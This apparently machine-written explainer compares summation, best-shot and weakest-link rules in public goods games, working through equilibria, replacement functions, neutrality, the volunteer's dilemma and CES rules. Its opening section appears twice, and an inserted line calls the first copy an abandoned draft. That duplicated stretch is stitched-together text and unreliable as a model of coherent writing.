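# Best-shot and summation in public goods games: how the rule that combines contributions shapes equilibrium

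## Public goods and the rules that combine contributions

A public good is something that everyone in a group can enjoy once someone has produced it, and that one person's use does not diminish. Economists call the first property non-excludability and the second non-rivalry. Papadimitriou and Peng (2021), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks*, give scientific knowledge, open-source software, vaccination against an infectious disease and a clean environment as examples. Producing such goods takes money, labour or effort, and the amount a person puts in is that person's contribution. The contributor alone gives this up while everyone benefits, so each person has a reason to let others contribute instead. Free-riding means enjoying the good while contributing nothing, or less than one would contribute alone.

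Economists study the problem with a public goods game. Each player chooses how much to contribute, usually without knowing what the others have chosen. A rule turns the contributions into an amount of the good, and each player receives the benefit of that amount minus the cost of their own contribution. Traditionally, the rule was addition, so the amount of the good was the total contributed. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer asked what happens to voluntary provision under other rules, such as when only the largest or only the smallest contribution matters. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, credit Hirshleifer with the name "social composition function" for the rule; other writers call it an aggregation rule. Sandler (2006), in *Hirshleifer's Social Composition Function in Defense Economics*, applies the idea to burden-sharing in alliances, counter-terrorism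 and the spread of weapons.

### Three rules

Write g₁, g₂, …, gₙ for the contributions of n players and X for the amount enjoyed (some papers write G instead). The three rules are then:

- Summation: X = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ
- Best-shot: X = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)
- Weakest-link: X = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates all three rules with the defence of a city. If the city has one wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined effort, the rule is summation. If the wall varies in height and the city is only as safe as the lowest point, the rule is weakest-link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the rule is best-shot.

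The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond gives cuts in greenhouse gases as an example of a summation good, since one country's cuts are not enough if others keep polluting. Best-shot applies when several laboratories are looking for a cure for the same disease. If all patients will take the best drug, the money spent on developing the second-best does not benefit them.

Hirshleifer's example of the weakest-link rule is an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant decides how high a dyke to build along their own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest one. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that an inhabitant could build a dyke around the whole of their own land. Suppose the island is square and two people own half each. Each owner's coast is as long as two sides of the square, and the boundary between them is as long as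 one. An owner who builds a dyke half as long again can therefore be safe whatever the neighbour does, and the two can end up with different amounts of protection. The objection seems right to me about the island's geography, but it limits the example more than the weakest-link rule.

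## Public goods and the rules that combine contributions

*The text above is an abandoned partial draft. Please discard it; the complete section starts at the next heading.*

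## Public goods and the rules that combine contributions

A public good is something that everyone in a group can enjoy once it is produced (non-excludability) and that one person's use does not diminish (non-rivalry). Papadimitriou and Peng (2021), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks*, give scientific knowledge, open-source software, vaccination against an infectious disease and a clean environment as examples. A person's contribution is the money, labour or effort they put into producing the good. Only the contributor gives it up, but everyone benefits, so each person has a reason to let others contribute instead. Free-riding means enjoying the good while contributing nothing, or less than one would contribute alone.

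Economists study the problem with a public goods game. Each player chooses how much to contribute, usually without knowing what the others have chosen. A rule determines how much of the good the contributions provide, and each player receives the benefit of that amount minus the cost of their own contribution. Traditionally, the rule was to add the contributions together. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer asked what happens to voluntary provision under other rules, such as counting only the largest contribution or only the smallest. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, credit Hirshleifer with naming the rule the "social composition function", though other writers call it an aggregation rule. Sandler (2006), in *Hirshleifer's Social Composition Function in Defense Economics*, applies the idea to burden-sharing in alliances, counter-terrorism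 and the spread of weapons.

### Three rules

Write g₁, g₂, …, gₙ for the contributions of n players and X for the amount enjoyed (some papers write G instead). The three rules are then:

- Summation: X = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ
- Best-shot: X = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)
- Weakest-link: X = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates all three rules with the defence of a city. The rule is summation if the city has one wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined effort. It is weakest-link if the wall varies in height and the city's safety depends on the lowest point. It is best-shot if there are several walls and only the highest one matters.

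The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond gives cuts in greenhouse gases as an example of a summation good, since one country's cuts are not enough if others keep polluting. A cure for a disease is a best-shot good when several laboratories are looking for one. If all patients will take the best drug, patients gain nothing from the money spent on the second-best.

Hirshleifer illustrates the weakest-link rule with an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant decides how high a dyke to build along their own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest one. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that an inhabitant could build a dyke around the whole of their own land. Suppose the island is square and two people each own a rectangular half. Each owner's coast is as long as two sides of the square, and the boundary between them is as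 long as one. By building 50% more dyke, an owner can be safe whatever the neighbour does, so the two can end up with different amounts of protection. Anarchia fits the weakest-link formula only if such private dykes are impossible or too expensive.

### Payoffs, and who shares the good

In its simplest form, the payoff of player i is

payoff of i = b(X) − c(gᵢ)

where b(X) is the benefit of enjoying the amount X and c(gᵢ) is the cost of contributing gᵢ. The benefit depends on what everyone does and the cost only on what player i does. When player i weighs up another unit, the good it would do the other players does not enter the calculation.

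Published models vary this form. In Varian's model, X determines the probability that a system works, each player attaches a value to its working, and effort has a constant cost per unit. Cornes and Hartley instead give each player an income to divide between the public good and private consumption, so a player's willingness to contribute can depend on that income. The subtraction above omits such income effects.

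A good is divisible if players can contribute any amount, as with money or hours of work. It is indivisible if each player only decides whether to provide it, so every contribution is 0 or 1. For an indivisible good, the total under summation is the number of contributors, while the outcome under best-shot depends only on whether at least one player contributes.

So far everyone has enjoyed the same X, but many goods reach only some people. *Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) studies goods that people share along social or geographic links, where each person benefits only from their own contribution and those of direct neighbours. The amount enjoyed can therefore differ from player to player. In a line of three players, player 2 is linked to both of the others. If players 1, 2 and 3 contribute 3, 1 and 0 units respectively, then under summation players 1 and 2 each enjoy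 4 units, but player 3, who has no link to player 1, enjoys only 1. Under best-shot the amounts are 3, 3 and 1.

### Best responses and equilibrium

A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, in which everyone plays a best response, so nobody can gain by changing only their own action. The equilibrium is pure if every player takes a definite action and mixed if some players randomise.

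Brooks reprints an example from a 1998 textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer. Two players each decide whether to contribute to an indivisible weakest-link good. Contributing costs 1, and each player receives a benefit of 2 if both contribute and nothing otherwise. If the other player contributes, the best response is to contribute too, for a net payoff of 1. If the other does not, contributing loses 1. So there are two pure equilibria, one in which both contribute and one in which neither does. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each contributes with probability one half. Contributing then has an expected benefit of 1 and a cost of 1, so its expected net payoff is zero, the same as not contributing.

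Both players prefer the equilibrium in which they contribute, but an equilibrium need not be good for the group, and a game can have more than one. Some games have no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which no player randomises. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

### What one more unit adds

The contributions are again (3, 1, 0), but this time in a single group where everyone enjoys the same amount. The sum is 4, the largest contribution is 3 and the smallest is 0. One player at a time then adds a unit.

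| Who adds a unit | New contributions | Summation (was 4) | Best-shot (was 3) | Weakest-link (was 0) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Player 1 | (4, 1, 0) | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Player 2 | (3, 2, 0) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 3 | (3, 1, 1) | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Under summation, an added unit from any player raises the amount of the good. Under best-shot, an added unit raises the amount only if it raises the maximum contribution, and here only player 1 can do that with a single unit. Player 2 would have to add three units, going from 1 to 4, to raise the maximum by one. Under weakest-link, only an added unit from player 3 raises the amount.

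Under best-shot, player 2 in (3, 1, 0) can withdraw their one unit, save its cost and get the same benefit as before. So (3, 1, 0) cannot be an equilibrium for any benefit function, as long as contributing is costly. Under summation it can be one, for instance if all three players have the same payoffs and each wants a total of exactly 4. Most of the differences between the two rules in who contributes and how many equilibria exist come from this difference in what a unit adds.

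In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) corrected the original article's diagram of two people, A and B, under weakest-link. When A contributes less than B, a further unit from B does nothing for A, so A's indifference curves (the lines joining outcomes that A ranks equally) must run straight up as B's contribution grows. The original curves did not. The corrected diagram shows A matching B's contribution up to the most A would ever want to give, then giving that amount however much more B gives.

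The faulty diagram, Hirshleifer added, came closer to describing rules that lie between summation and weakest-link. These rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give each rank a weight:

X = w₁ × (smallest) + w₂ × (next smallest) + … + wₙ × (largest)

The rule is summation if all the weights are 1, weakest-link if the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, and best-shot if the largest contribution has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. An extra unit of contribution that leaves the ranking unchanged increases the public good by the weight on its contributor's rank. Varying the exponent in the CES rule also connects these three cases.

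### How other people's contributions replace one's own

Actions are strategic substitutes if a player wants to contribute less when others contribute more. This is true under best-shot, and under summation when each further unit of the good is worth less than the one before. The two rules differ in how others' contributions replace a player's own.

Suppose a player values the first unit of a good at 4, the second at 3, the third at 2 and the fourth at ½, and can contribute whole units at a cost of 1 each. If nobody else contributed, this player would contribute three units, because the fourth costs more than it is worth. This amount is called the player's stand-alone level. It brings a benefit of 9 at a cost of 3, for a payoff of 6. With one other player, the best responses are as follows.

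| The other player contributes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best response under summation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best response under best-shot | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best response under weakest-link | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Under summation, the player contributes one unit less for each unit the other player contributes, so the total stays at 3 until the other player alone supplies more than that. Under best-shot, the player still contributes three units when the other player contributes one, because contributing yields a payoff of 6 and free-riding yields only 4. When the other player contributes two units, free-riding yields 7, so the player's contribution drops from three to zero, and the player accepts two units of the good instead of three in order to get them without contributing. Cornes and Hartley derive the same jump for a divisible good, where a player gives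 the full stand-alone amount if the others' largest contribution is below a critical level and nothing if it is above.

Under the weakest-link rule, by contrast, a larger contribution from one player makes the other player's units useful. Each player's best response therefore rises with the other's contribution, up to the stand-alone level. Economists call such actions strategic complements.

The substitution also has different causes under the two rules. Suppose the indivisible good from the earlier example still costs 1 to provide, and each unit of X is worth 2, with no diminishing benefits. Under summation, a contribution adds 2 for a cost of 1 whatever the others do, so everyone contributes. Under best-shot, a contribution adds 2 if nobody else has contributed and 0 if somebody has. One player's contribution can therefore discourage another's under best-shot even when benefits don't diminish,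 because only the largest contribution counts and a second payment for the good is wasted. Under summation, this can happen only if benefits diminish.

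## One group sharing one good: summation against best-shot

To compare the two rules, it helps to hold everything else fixed. Suppose two players each have an income of 8 to split between a public good and private consumption. A player who contributes g keeps 8 − g, and the payoff is

payoff = private consumption × G = (8 − g) × G

where G is the amount of the public good (X in the previous section). Because the payoff is a product, a player wants some of each. A player with nobody else to rely on would contribute 4 and keep 4, for a payoff of 16. The stand-alone level is therefore 4 under both rules, since a single contribution is both the sum and the maximum.

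### Summation has one equilibrium

The income-8 game under summation is a simple case of the standard model of voluntary giving from *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986). The model's main assumption is that both goods are normal, meaning that a player who becomes richer wants more of each.

If player 2 contributes g₂, player 1 maximises (8 − g₁)(g₁ + g₂). The maximum comes where 8 − g₁ = g₁ + g₂, so player 1 contributes until private consumption equals the total amount of the public good. Solving for g₁ gives

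g₁ = 4 − g₂/2

Each unit that player 2 contributes reduces player 1's contribution by only half a unit. In the previous section's whole-unit example, which had no income effects, the reduction was a full unit. Here player 2's contribution in effect makes player 1 richer, and player 1 spends half of the gain on private consumption.

By symmetry, player 2 follows the same formula, and both formulas hold only when each player contributes 8/3. Then G = 16/3, each player keeps 16/3, and each payoff is (16/3)², or about 28.4.

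With many players, each best response depends on what all the others do, and solving for them together becomes laborious. Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, avoid this by asking a different question. If the total in equilibrium is G, including the player's own contribution, how much must this player be contributing? They call the answer the player's replacement function, r(G). In the example a contributor's private consumption always equals G, so

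r(G) = 8 − G for G between 4 and 8, and 0 for G above 8

The function's name comes from a thought experiment. If 2 units are taken away from a total of 6, a player who sees others contributing the remaining 4 will contribute 4 − 4/2 = 2, exactly replacing what was taken. The function is undefined for totals below the stand-alone level of 4. At a total of 3, the formula gives a contribution of 5, which would require the others to contribute −2.

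An equilibrium is then a total at which the replacement values add up to that same total. With two players:

| Total G | Each player's r(G) | Sum of the two |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 16/3 | 8/3 | 16/3 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The players' contributions would add up to the total only if the total were 16/3. Together they would contribute more than any lower total and less than any higher one.

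The same argument works for any number of players with different incomes and tastes. Normality makes each replacement function fall as G rises, because a player who enjoys more of the public good also wants more private consumption and so has less income left to contribute. The functions are continuous, so their sum is a continuous curve that never rises. At the largest stand-alone level, the player with that level would contribute all of G, so the sum is at least G. At very high totals the sum is below G, because nobody can contribute more than their income. The curve must therefore cross the rising line "sum = G" exactly once, so there is exactly one equilibrium.

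Bergstrom, Blume and Varian had already proved this result with a longer proof. They used a fixed-point theorem to show that an equilibrium exists and a separate argument to show that there is only one. In 1992 they tightened the uniqueness proof after the economist Clive Fraser raised concerns about it. With replacement functions, a single curve is enough to show both existence and uniqueness.

### Small transfers between contributors change nothing

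Suppose player 1 gives one unit of income to player 2, so that their incomes are 7 and 9. Player 1 now contributes 5/3 and player 2 contributes 11/3. The total is still 16/3, each player still keeps 16/3, and both payoffs are still about 28.4.

Economists call this neutrality. It holds because a contributor's private consumption depends only on G. If the total is unchanged, player 2 wants the same private consumption as before and so contributes the whole extra unit, while player 1 contributes one unit less. These changes cancel, so the old total is still an equilibrium, and it is the only one. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, trace the result to a 1983 paper by Warr and note that it does not depend on a particular utility function.

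Among contributors with the same preferences, income therefore has no effect on well-being. The player with 9 contributes two units more than the player with 7 and is no better off. Similarly, if a government taxes each player one unit and spends the two units on the public good, each player contributes one unit less, and the total stays at 16/3.

Neutrality holds only for transfers up to 8/3, player 1's initial contribution. Player 1 can offset the lost income only by contributing less, so after a larger transfer player 1 contributes nothing and has to consume less, and the total changes.

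### Best-shot has one contributor, but it could be either player

Now let G be the larger of the two contributions. As before, a player contributes the stand-alone level if the other's contribution is below a critical level, and nothing if it is above. If player 2 contributes M, player 1 gets 16 by contributing 4 and 8M by free-riding, so the critical level is M = 2.

With an income of w instead of 8, the stand-alone level is w/2 and yields w²/4, while free-riding yields wM. The critical level is therefore w/4, as Cornes and Hartley also find. The player will accept half as much of the public good as they would have provided alone if someone else provides it.

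Finding the pure equilibria takes three steps:

1. At most one player contributes. As before, a player below the maximum would withdraw. If two players tie for the maximum, either can withdraw without reducing G.
2. Somebody contributes, because a player who expects nothing from the others will contribute their stand-alone level. The lone contributor must therefore be giving exactly that amount.
3. Everyone else has to be willing to free-ride on it, so the contributor's stand-alone level must be at least as high as every other player's critical level.

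Cornes and Hartley call a player who passes the test in step 3 "potentially active", and there is one pure equilibrium for each such player. At least one always exists, because a player's critical level is below their own stand-alone level, so the player with the highest stand-alone level always passes. If the players are identical, all of them pass, and a group of n has n pure equilibria.

In the income-8 game the stand-alone level of 4 is above the critical level of 2, so both players are potentially active. The equilibria are (4, 0) and (0, 4). In each, the contributor's payoff is 4 × 4 = 16 and the free-rider's is 8 × 4 = 32.

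| | Contributions | G | Payoffs |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Summation | 8/3 and 8/3 | 16/3 | 28.4 and 28.4 |
| Best-shot, player 1 contributes | 4 and 0 | 4 | 16 and 32 |
| Best-shot, player 2 contributes | 0 and 4 | 4 | 32 and 16 |

The best-shot contributor is no better off than if they were alone. The free-rider is better off than either player under summation, even though there is less of the public good, because the free-rider keeps their whole income. Each player wants the other to contribute, and the game does not determine which of them will.

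### How far each equilibrium falls short, and what more players add

Under summation, the players could do better by agreeing to contribute 4 each. G would then be 8, and each would keep 4, for a payoff of 32. Under best-shot, they could reach the same payoffs only if one transferred income to the other. Player 1 would give 4 units to player 2, who would contribute 8 out of an income of 12, leaving each with 4 to consume. Neither plan is an equilibrium. Under summation, a player who expects 4 from the other would rather contribute 2. Under best-shot, a player with an income of 12 would rather contribute 6 than 8.

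Adding players widens the gap. With n players who each have an income of 8, the replacement values add up to n(8 − G). Setting this equal to G gives

G = 8n/(n + 1)

Under summation, the total is 6 for three players and about 7.3 for ten, who each contribute about 0.73. The total never reaches 8, however large the group. Under best-shot it stays at 4 for any n, because one person contributes and everyone else free-rides. If the players could agree on a plan that treated everyone equally, each would keep 4 and the public good would be 4n, so ten players would have 40 units instead of 7.3 or 4. With three or more players, everyone under summation is better off than even the best-shot free-rider. With three players, each has a payoff of 36 under summation, while the best-shot free-rider has 32.

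The formula also shows how little a large group's total contribution responds to extra income. If one of n contributors receives an extra unit of income, the total rises by 1/(n + 1) of a unit, because the others cut back. This matches a calculation by Cornes and Hartley for contributors who would each spend half of any extra income on the public good. The increase is 1/11 of a unit with ten contributors and 1/101 with a hundred.

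When incomes differ, a smaller share of people also contribute in a larger group under summation. A player in this example contributes only if their income is above G, and G rises as people join. Suppose half of the players have an income of 8 and half have 6. With two of each, G is 5.6 and everyone contributes. With three of each, G reaches 6 and the players with 6 stop contributing, so the better-off half supply everything. If incomes are spread over a continuous range, the cut-off keeps rising towards the highest income as the group grows. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that the fraction of people who contribute shrinks to zero as the economy grows. Andreoni took this as evidence against using the model to explain charity, since it conflicts with even the broadest facts about who gives.

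### Unequal incomes

The table below keeps the two players' combined income at 16 and divides it in three ways.

| Incomes | Summation: contributions | Summation: payoffs | Best-shot: contributions | Best-shot: payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 2.67 and 2.67 | 28.4 and 28.4 | 4 and 0, or 0 and 4 | 16 and 32, or 32 and 16 |
| 6 and 10 | 0.67 and 4.67 | 28.4 and 28.4 | 3 and 0, or 0 and 5 | 9 and 30, or 30 and 25 |
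| 4 and 12 | 0 and 6 | 24 and 36 | 0 and 6 | 24 and 36 |

Under summation, nothing the players care about changes from the first row to the second. There is no neutrality under best-shot, because the public good is half of the contributor's income, so any transfer to or from the contributor changes it.

In the last row, the two rules give the same result. Under summation, the richer player would provide 6 alone, and a player with an income of 4 would not add to that. Under best-shot, the poorer player's stand-alone level of 2 is below the richer player's critical level of 3, so the richer player would never free-ride on the poorer one. This rules out the equilibrium in which only the poorer player contributes. The richer player is therefore the only contributor under both rules and provides 6, so the sum and the maximum are equal.

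When the richer player is less than twice as rich as the poorer one, both contribute under summation, and either can be the sole contributor under best-shot. Above that ratio, the richer player is the sole contributor under both rules. The cut-off is the same for both rules only because of the payoff function. If the payoff were private consumption squared times G, the poorer player would stop contributing under summation at a ratio of 1.5, but the best-shot equilibrium in which the poorer player contributes would disappear only above 2.25. Between those ratios, the richer player would be the sole contributor under summation, while either player could be under best-shot.

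### A gift that pays for itself

Suppose again that both incomes are 8 and the rule is best-shot, and that player 1 expects to be the one who contributes. Player 1's payoff will be 16 and player 2's will be 32. Cornes and Hartley point out that player 1 can do better by giving player 2 four units of income before the game starts. The incomes are then 4 and 12. In the only equilibrium, player 2 contributes 6 and the payoffs are 24 and 36, so both players gain and there is no longer any doubt about who will contribute.

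A gift benefits both players only if it is between about 3.3 and 5.7. After a gift of t, player 2 contributes (8 + t)/2 and has a payoff of (8 + t)²/4, which is above 32 only if t is more than about 3.3. Player 1's payoff is (64 − t²)/2, which is above 16 only if t is less than about 5.7. Player 1 would prefer to give as little as player 2 will accept, for a payoff of about 26.5.

Under summation, the same gift of 4 raises player 2's payoff from 28.4 to 36 but lowers player 1's from 28.4 to 24. The first 8/3 units have no effect on either payoff, and the rest comes out of player 1's own consumption. Under best-shot, the gift helps player 1 only by releasing them from the role of contributor. If they had expected to free-ride, it would lower their payoff from 32 to 24.

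Transfers can also benefit everyone under summation, but for a different reason, and they take more people. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Cornes and Sandler in which several non-contributors each give a little to a lone contributor. Suppose one player has an income of 12 and four others have 5 each. The player with 12 contributes 6, which gives the contributor a payoff of 36 and each of the others 30. If each of the four gives the contributor one unit, the contributor has 16 and contributes 8. The contributor's payoff rises to 64, and each of the others gets 4 × 8 = 32. Each non-contributor gives up one unit of income and receives two extra units of the public good, because the other three also give. None of them would do this alone, so they have to act together. The calculation is the same under best-shot, since only one player contributes before and after the transfers.

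Both cases make incomes less equal. Faias and colleagues also report a proof by Itaya, de Meza and Myles that equal incomes do not maximise social welfare in the summation model. The two-player game shows why. Once player 1 has given away 8/3 and stopped contributing, a small further gift raises player 2's payoff by twice as much as it lowers player 1's. Their payoffs are equal at that point, so the gift raises a welfare measure that treats them alike.

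### When nobody knows whose turn it is

Identical players in a best-shot game have several pure equilibria and no obvious way to choose one. If they cannot communicate, they may each contribute with some probability instead. This is easiest to study with an indivisible good that a single contributor can provide. Let the good be worth 1 to each player and let contributing cost c, between 0 and 1. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann 1985) introduced the game under that name, as a model of emergencies in which each bystander leaves it to the others to help.

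A contributor is sure of 1 − c. A player who does not contribute receives 1 if at least one of the other n − 1 players does, and 0 otherwise. Let q be the probability that a player does not contribute. Players will randomise only if both choices are equally good:

1 − c = 1 − qⁿ⁻¹

So qⁿ⁻¹ = c, and each player stays out with probability q = c^(1/(n−1)). The probability that all n stay out, and nobody provides the good, is

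qⁿ = c^(n/(n−1))

At c = 0.5 the figures are as follows.

| Players | Probability that a given player contributes | Probability that nobody contributes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.497 |

As expected, each person contributes less often in a larger group. More surprisingly, the last column shows that help also becomes less likely overall, even though more people could provide it. This is because a player randomises only if the probability that all of the *others* stay out equals c, whatever the size of the group. The probability that everyone stays out is c multiplied by the player's own probability of staying out, which approaches 1 as the group grows, so the chance of failure rises towards c.

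*Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) applies the game to theft. A thief takes 50 units from each member of a group, and any one victim can pay 25 to recover everyone's money. Because the cost is half the benefit, in the mixed equilibrium somebody acts with probability 0.75 when there are two victims and 0.58 when there are five. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments usually show that individuals contribute less often in larger groups, but not that the good is provided less often.

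The probability that nobody acts rises with the size of the group even when volunteers don't risk paying for something that another volunteer is also paying for. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom 2012) shows this in a version of the game where any number of people can volunteer but only one of them has to pay.

When everyone randomises in equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is 1 − c, the same as from contributing for certain, so players gain nothing from having others in the group. In a pure equilibrium, the contributor gets 1 − c and everyone else gets 1. Naming a volunteer would therefore leave the volunteer no worse off and everyone else better off.

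Differences between the players might help them settle on one equilibrium. Suppose that contributing costs one player 0.2 and the other 0.8. There are still two pure equilibria, but the one in which the low-cost player contributes stands out. In the mixed equilibrium, however, the low-cost player is less likely to contribute than the high-cost player. Each player must be indifferent between contributing and staying out, so the low-cost player stays out with probability 0.8 and the high-cost player with probability only 0.2. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann 1993) gives the example of three people watching someone drown. Only one of them can swim, and the swimmer is the least likely to jump in under the mixed equilibrium.

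That prediction is hard to believe, and Diekmann did not believe it. Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an outcome people expect because it is conspicuous, favours the equilibrium in which the swimmer acts alone. So does John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's formal theory of equilibrium selection. Przepiorka and Diekmann add that this equilibrium, unlike the mixed one, is evolutionarily stable. If they are right, a group with one clearly suitable volunteer should not find it harder to act as it grows.

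### Lone contributors under summation

In the cases so far, best-shot has normally led to a single contributor, while summation has done so only when incomes were far apart. In Varian's model of system reliability, however, summation almost always leads to a single contributor. Varian had computer systems in mind, where programmers and administrators all benefit from each other's work to keep the system running.

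Write vᵢ for player i's value of a working system, cᵢ for the cost of a unit of effort, and P for the probability that the system works. Each extra unit of effort raises P by less than the one before. Under summation a player wants to add effort until

vᵢ × (increase in P from one more unit of effort) = cᵢ

This condition gives each player a target for *total* effort, which is higher for players with a higher ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ. Each player adds just enough effort to bring the total up to their target, or none if the total is already above it. The player with the highest target therefore provides all the effort, because the resulting total is above everyone else's target. Players can share the effort only if they tie for the highest ratio, in which case they can divide it in any way.

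The players shared the cost in the income-8 game because contributing made them poorer and so less willing to give up more private consumption. In Varian's model, the next unit of effort always costs the same, so the keenest player can keep contributing alone. Summation can therefore produce a lone contributor, as best-shot can. With identical players, total effort under summation is the same for any number of players n, although the socially best amount rises with n.

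The following example shows where the rules still differ. Suppose the probability that the system fails is e^(−X), where X is the amount of effort that counts. Player A values a working system at 10 and pays 1 per unit of effort, a value-to-cost ratio of 10. Player B values it at 40 and pays 2 per unit, a ratio of 20. A's target is 2.3 units, which leaves a 10% chance of failure, and B's is 3.0 units, which leaves a 5% chance.

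Under summation, B provides 3.0 units and A provides nothing. A cannot be the sole provider in equilibrium, because B would add 0.7 units to A's 2.3, at a cost of 1.4, to reduce B's expected loss from failure by 2. Under best-shot, B cannot add to A's effort. To lower the chance of failure to 5%, B would have to provide all 3.0 units, at a cost of 6, for the same benefit of 2. B therefore provides nothing when A provides 2.3 units, so there are two equilibria, one with A as the sole provider and one with B.

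Varian treats best-shot as equivalent to summation and writes that only the player with the highest benefit-cost ratio will contribute. That describes one of the best-shot equilibria but overlooks the other, in which A does the work. The overlooked equilibrium is better for the pair, with a combined payoff of 42.7 compared with 41.5 when B does the work, because A's effort costs half as much.

Under summation, the only equilibrium can have the wrong person doing the work. B does everything because B cares most, even though A could do it more cheaply. The best plan for the two together has A provide 3.9 units, which reduces the chance of failure to 2%. Varian shows that a fine can bring this about under summation. If A has to pay 40 whenever the system fails, A faces B's losses as well as A's own, so A chooses the best amount and B has no reason to add to it.

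The order of moves can also change who contributes. Suppose B chooses first and A can see the choice. B does nothing, because that gives B a payoff of 36 instead of the 32 from contributing. A then provides 2.3 units, and the chance of failure is 10%, twice what it would be if both chose at once under summation. If A moves first, A does nothing and B provides 3.0 units. The system is therefore more reliable when the player with the lower benefit-cost ratio goes first. This holds under best-shot too, where moving in turn also determines which of the two equilibria the players reach.

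## Rules between the sum and the maximum

In the income-8 game, summation has one equilibrium with two contributors, while best-shot has two equilibria with one contributor each. To study what happens in between, Cornes and Hartley use a family of rules that contains both. This is the CES rule (short for "constant elasticity of substitution"), which economists mostly use to describe how a firm combines its inputs:

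G = (g₁^ρ + g₂^ρ + … + gₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ can be any number except 0. At ρ = 1, G is the sum. As ρ rises, the largest contribution counts for more and G approaches the maximum. As ρ falls towards −∞, G approaches the minimum. When ρ is negative, G is 0 if any player contributes nothing.

The table shows how much of the good two players get from 4 units, depending on how they divide them.

| ρ | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 4 and 0 |
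|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −10 | 1.87 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |
| ½ | 8.00 | 7.46 | 4 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.16 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.14 | 3.00 | 4 |

The figures are comparable only along a row, because ρ also changes the overall scale. Below 1, an equal split produces the most. Above 1, it is best for one player to give everything. This is because a small extra contribution from player i raises G at the rate

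(gᵢ/G)^(ρ−1)

When ρ is below 1, this rate is highest for the smallest contributor, and economists call the good weaker-link. When ρ is above 1, it is highest for the largest contributor, and the good is called better-shot. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that these milder forms are more common in international affairs than pure weakest-link or best-shot goods. They class pest eradication as weaker-link, since efforts beyond the smallest still help a little. They class the polio vaccine as better-shot, since Salk's and Sabin's vaccines were both useful, not only the better one.

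### Below 1, everybody contributes

Cornes and Hartley prove that when ρ is below 1 there is a unique equilibrium, as under summation. They again assume that both goods are normal, and for negative ρ they also assume that players with none of the public good would give up almost anything for a little of it. When ρ is negative, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes, because a lone contribution produces nothing, but the theorem covers only equilibria in which the players get some of the good.

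The proof resembles the one with replacement functions, but it uses each player's share, (gᵢ/G)^ρ. By the definition of the CES rule, the shares add up to 1. For each possible G, one can calculate the share each player would have if G were the equilibrium amount. These shares all fall as G rises if ρ is between 0 and 1, and all rise if ρ is negative. Either way, their total equals 1 at only one value of G. Contributions themselves would work less well, because they can rise or fall as G rises.

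Every player contributes something in this equilibrium. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the first small contribution is extremely productive, so giving nothing is never a best response. Under summation, the poorer player sometimes gave nothing.

In the income-8 game, the best responses are as follows.

| The other player contributes | 1 | 8/3 | 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best response at ρ = 1 | 3.50 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
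| Best response at ρ = ½ | 3.12 | 2.67 | 2.44 |
| Best response at ρ = −1 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.93 |

As under summation, a larger contribution from one player makes the other better off and so less inclined to contribute. When ρ is below 1, it also makes the other player's own contribution more productive, which is a reason to contribute more. The first effect is larger at ρ = ½, so contributions are strategic substitutes there, while the second is larger at ρ = −1, where they are strategic complements.

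All three rows have an equilibrium at 8/3 each. With n players, each contributes until

(8 − g) × (g/G)^(ρ−1) = G

If everyone gives the same amount g, then G^ρ = n·g^ρ, and the condition reduces to 8 − g = n·g. Each player therefore gives 8/(n + 1) whatever the value of ρ, although ρ does affect how much of the good those contributions produce.

### The weakest-link limit

Under the exact weakest-link rule, the equilibrium is no longer unique. Nobody gains by giving more than the smallest contribution, so everyone gives the same amount in equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley show that this amount can be anything from zero up to the lowest stand-alone level in the group. In the income-8 game, both players give the same amount g, which can be anything from 0 to 4, and each receives a payoff of (8 − g) × g. This payoff rises as g increases to 4, so both players rank the equilibria the same way,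 and the best one gives them 16 each.

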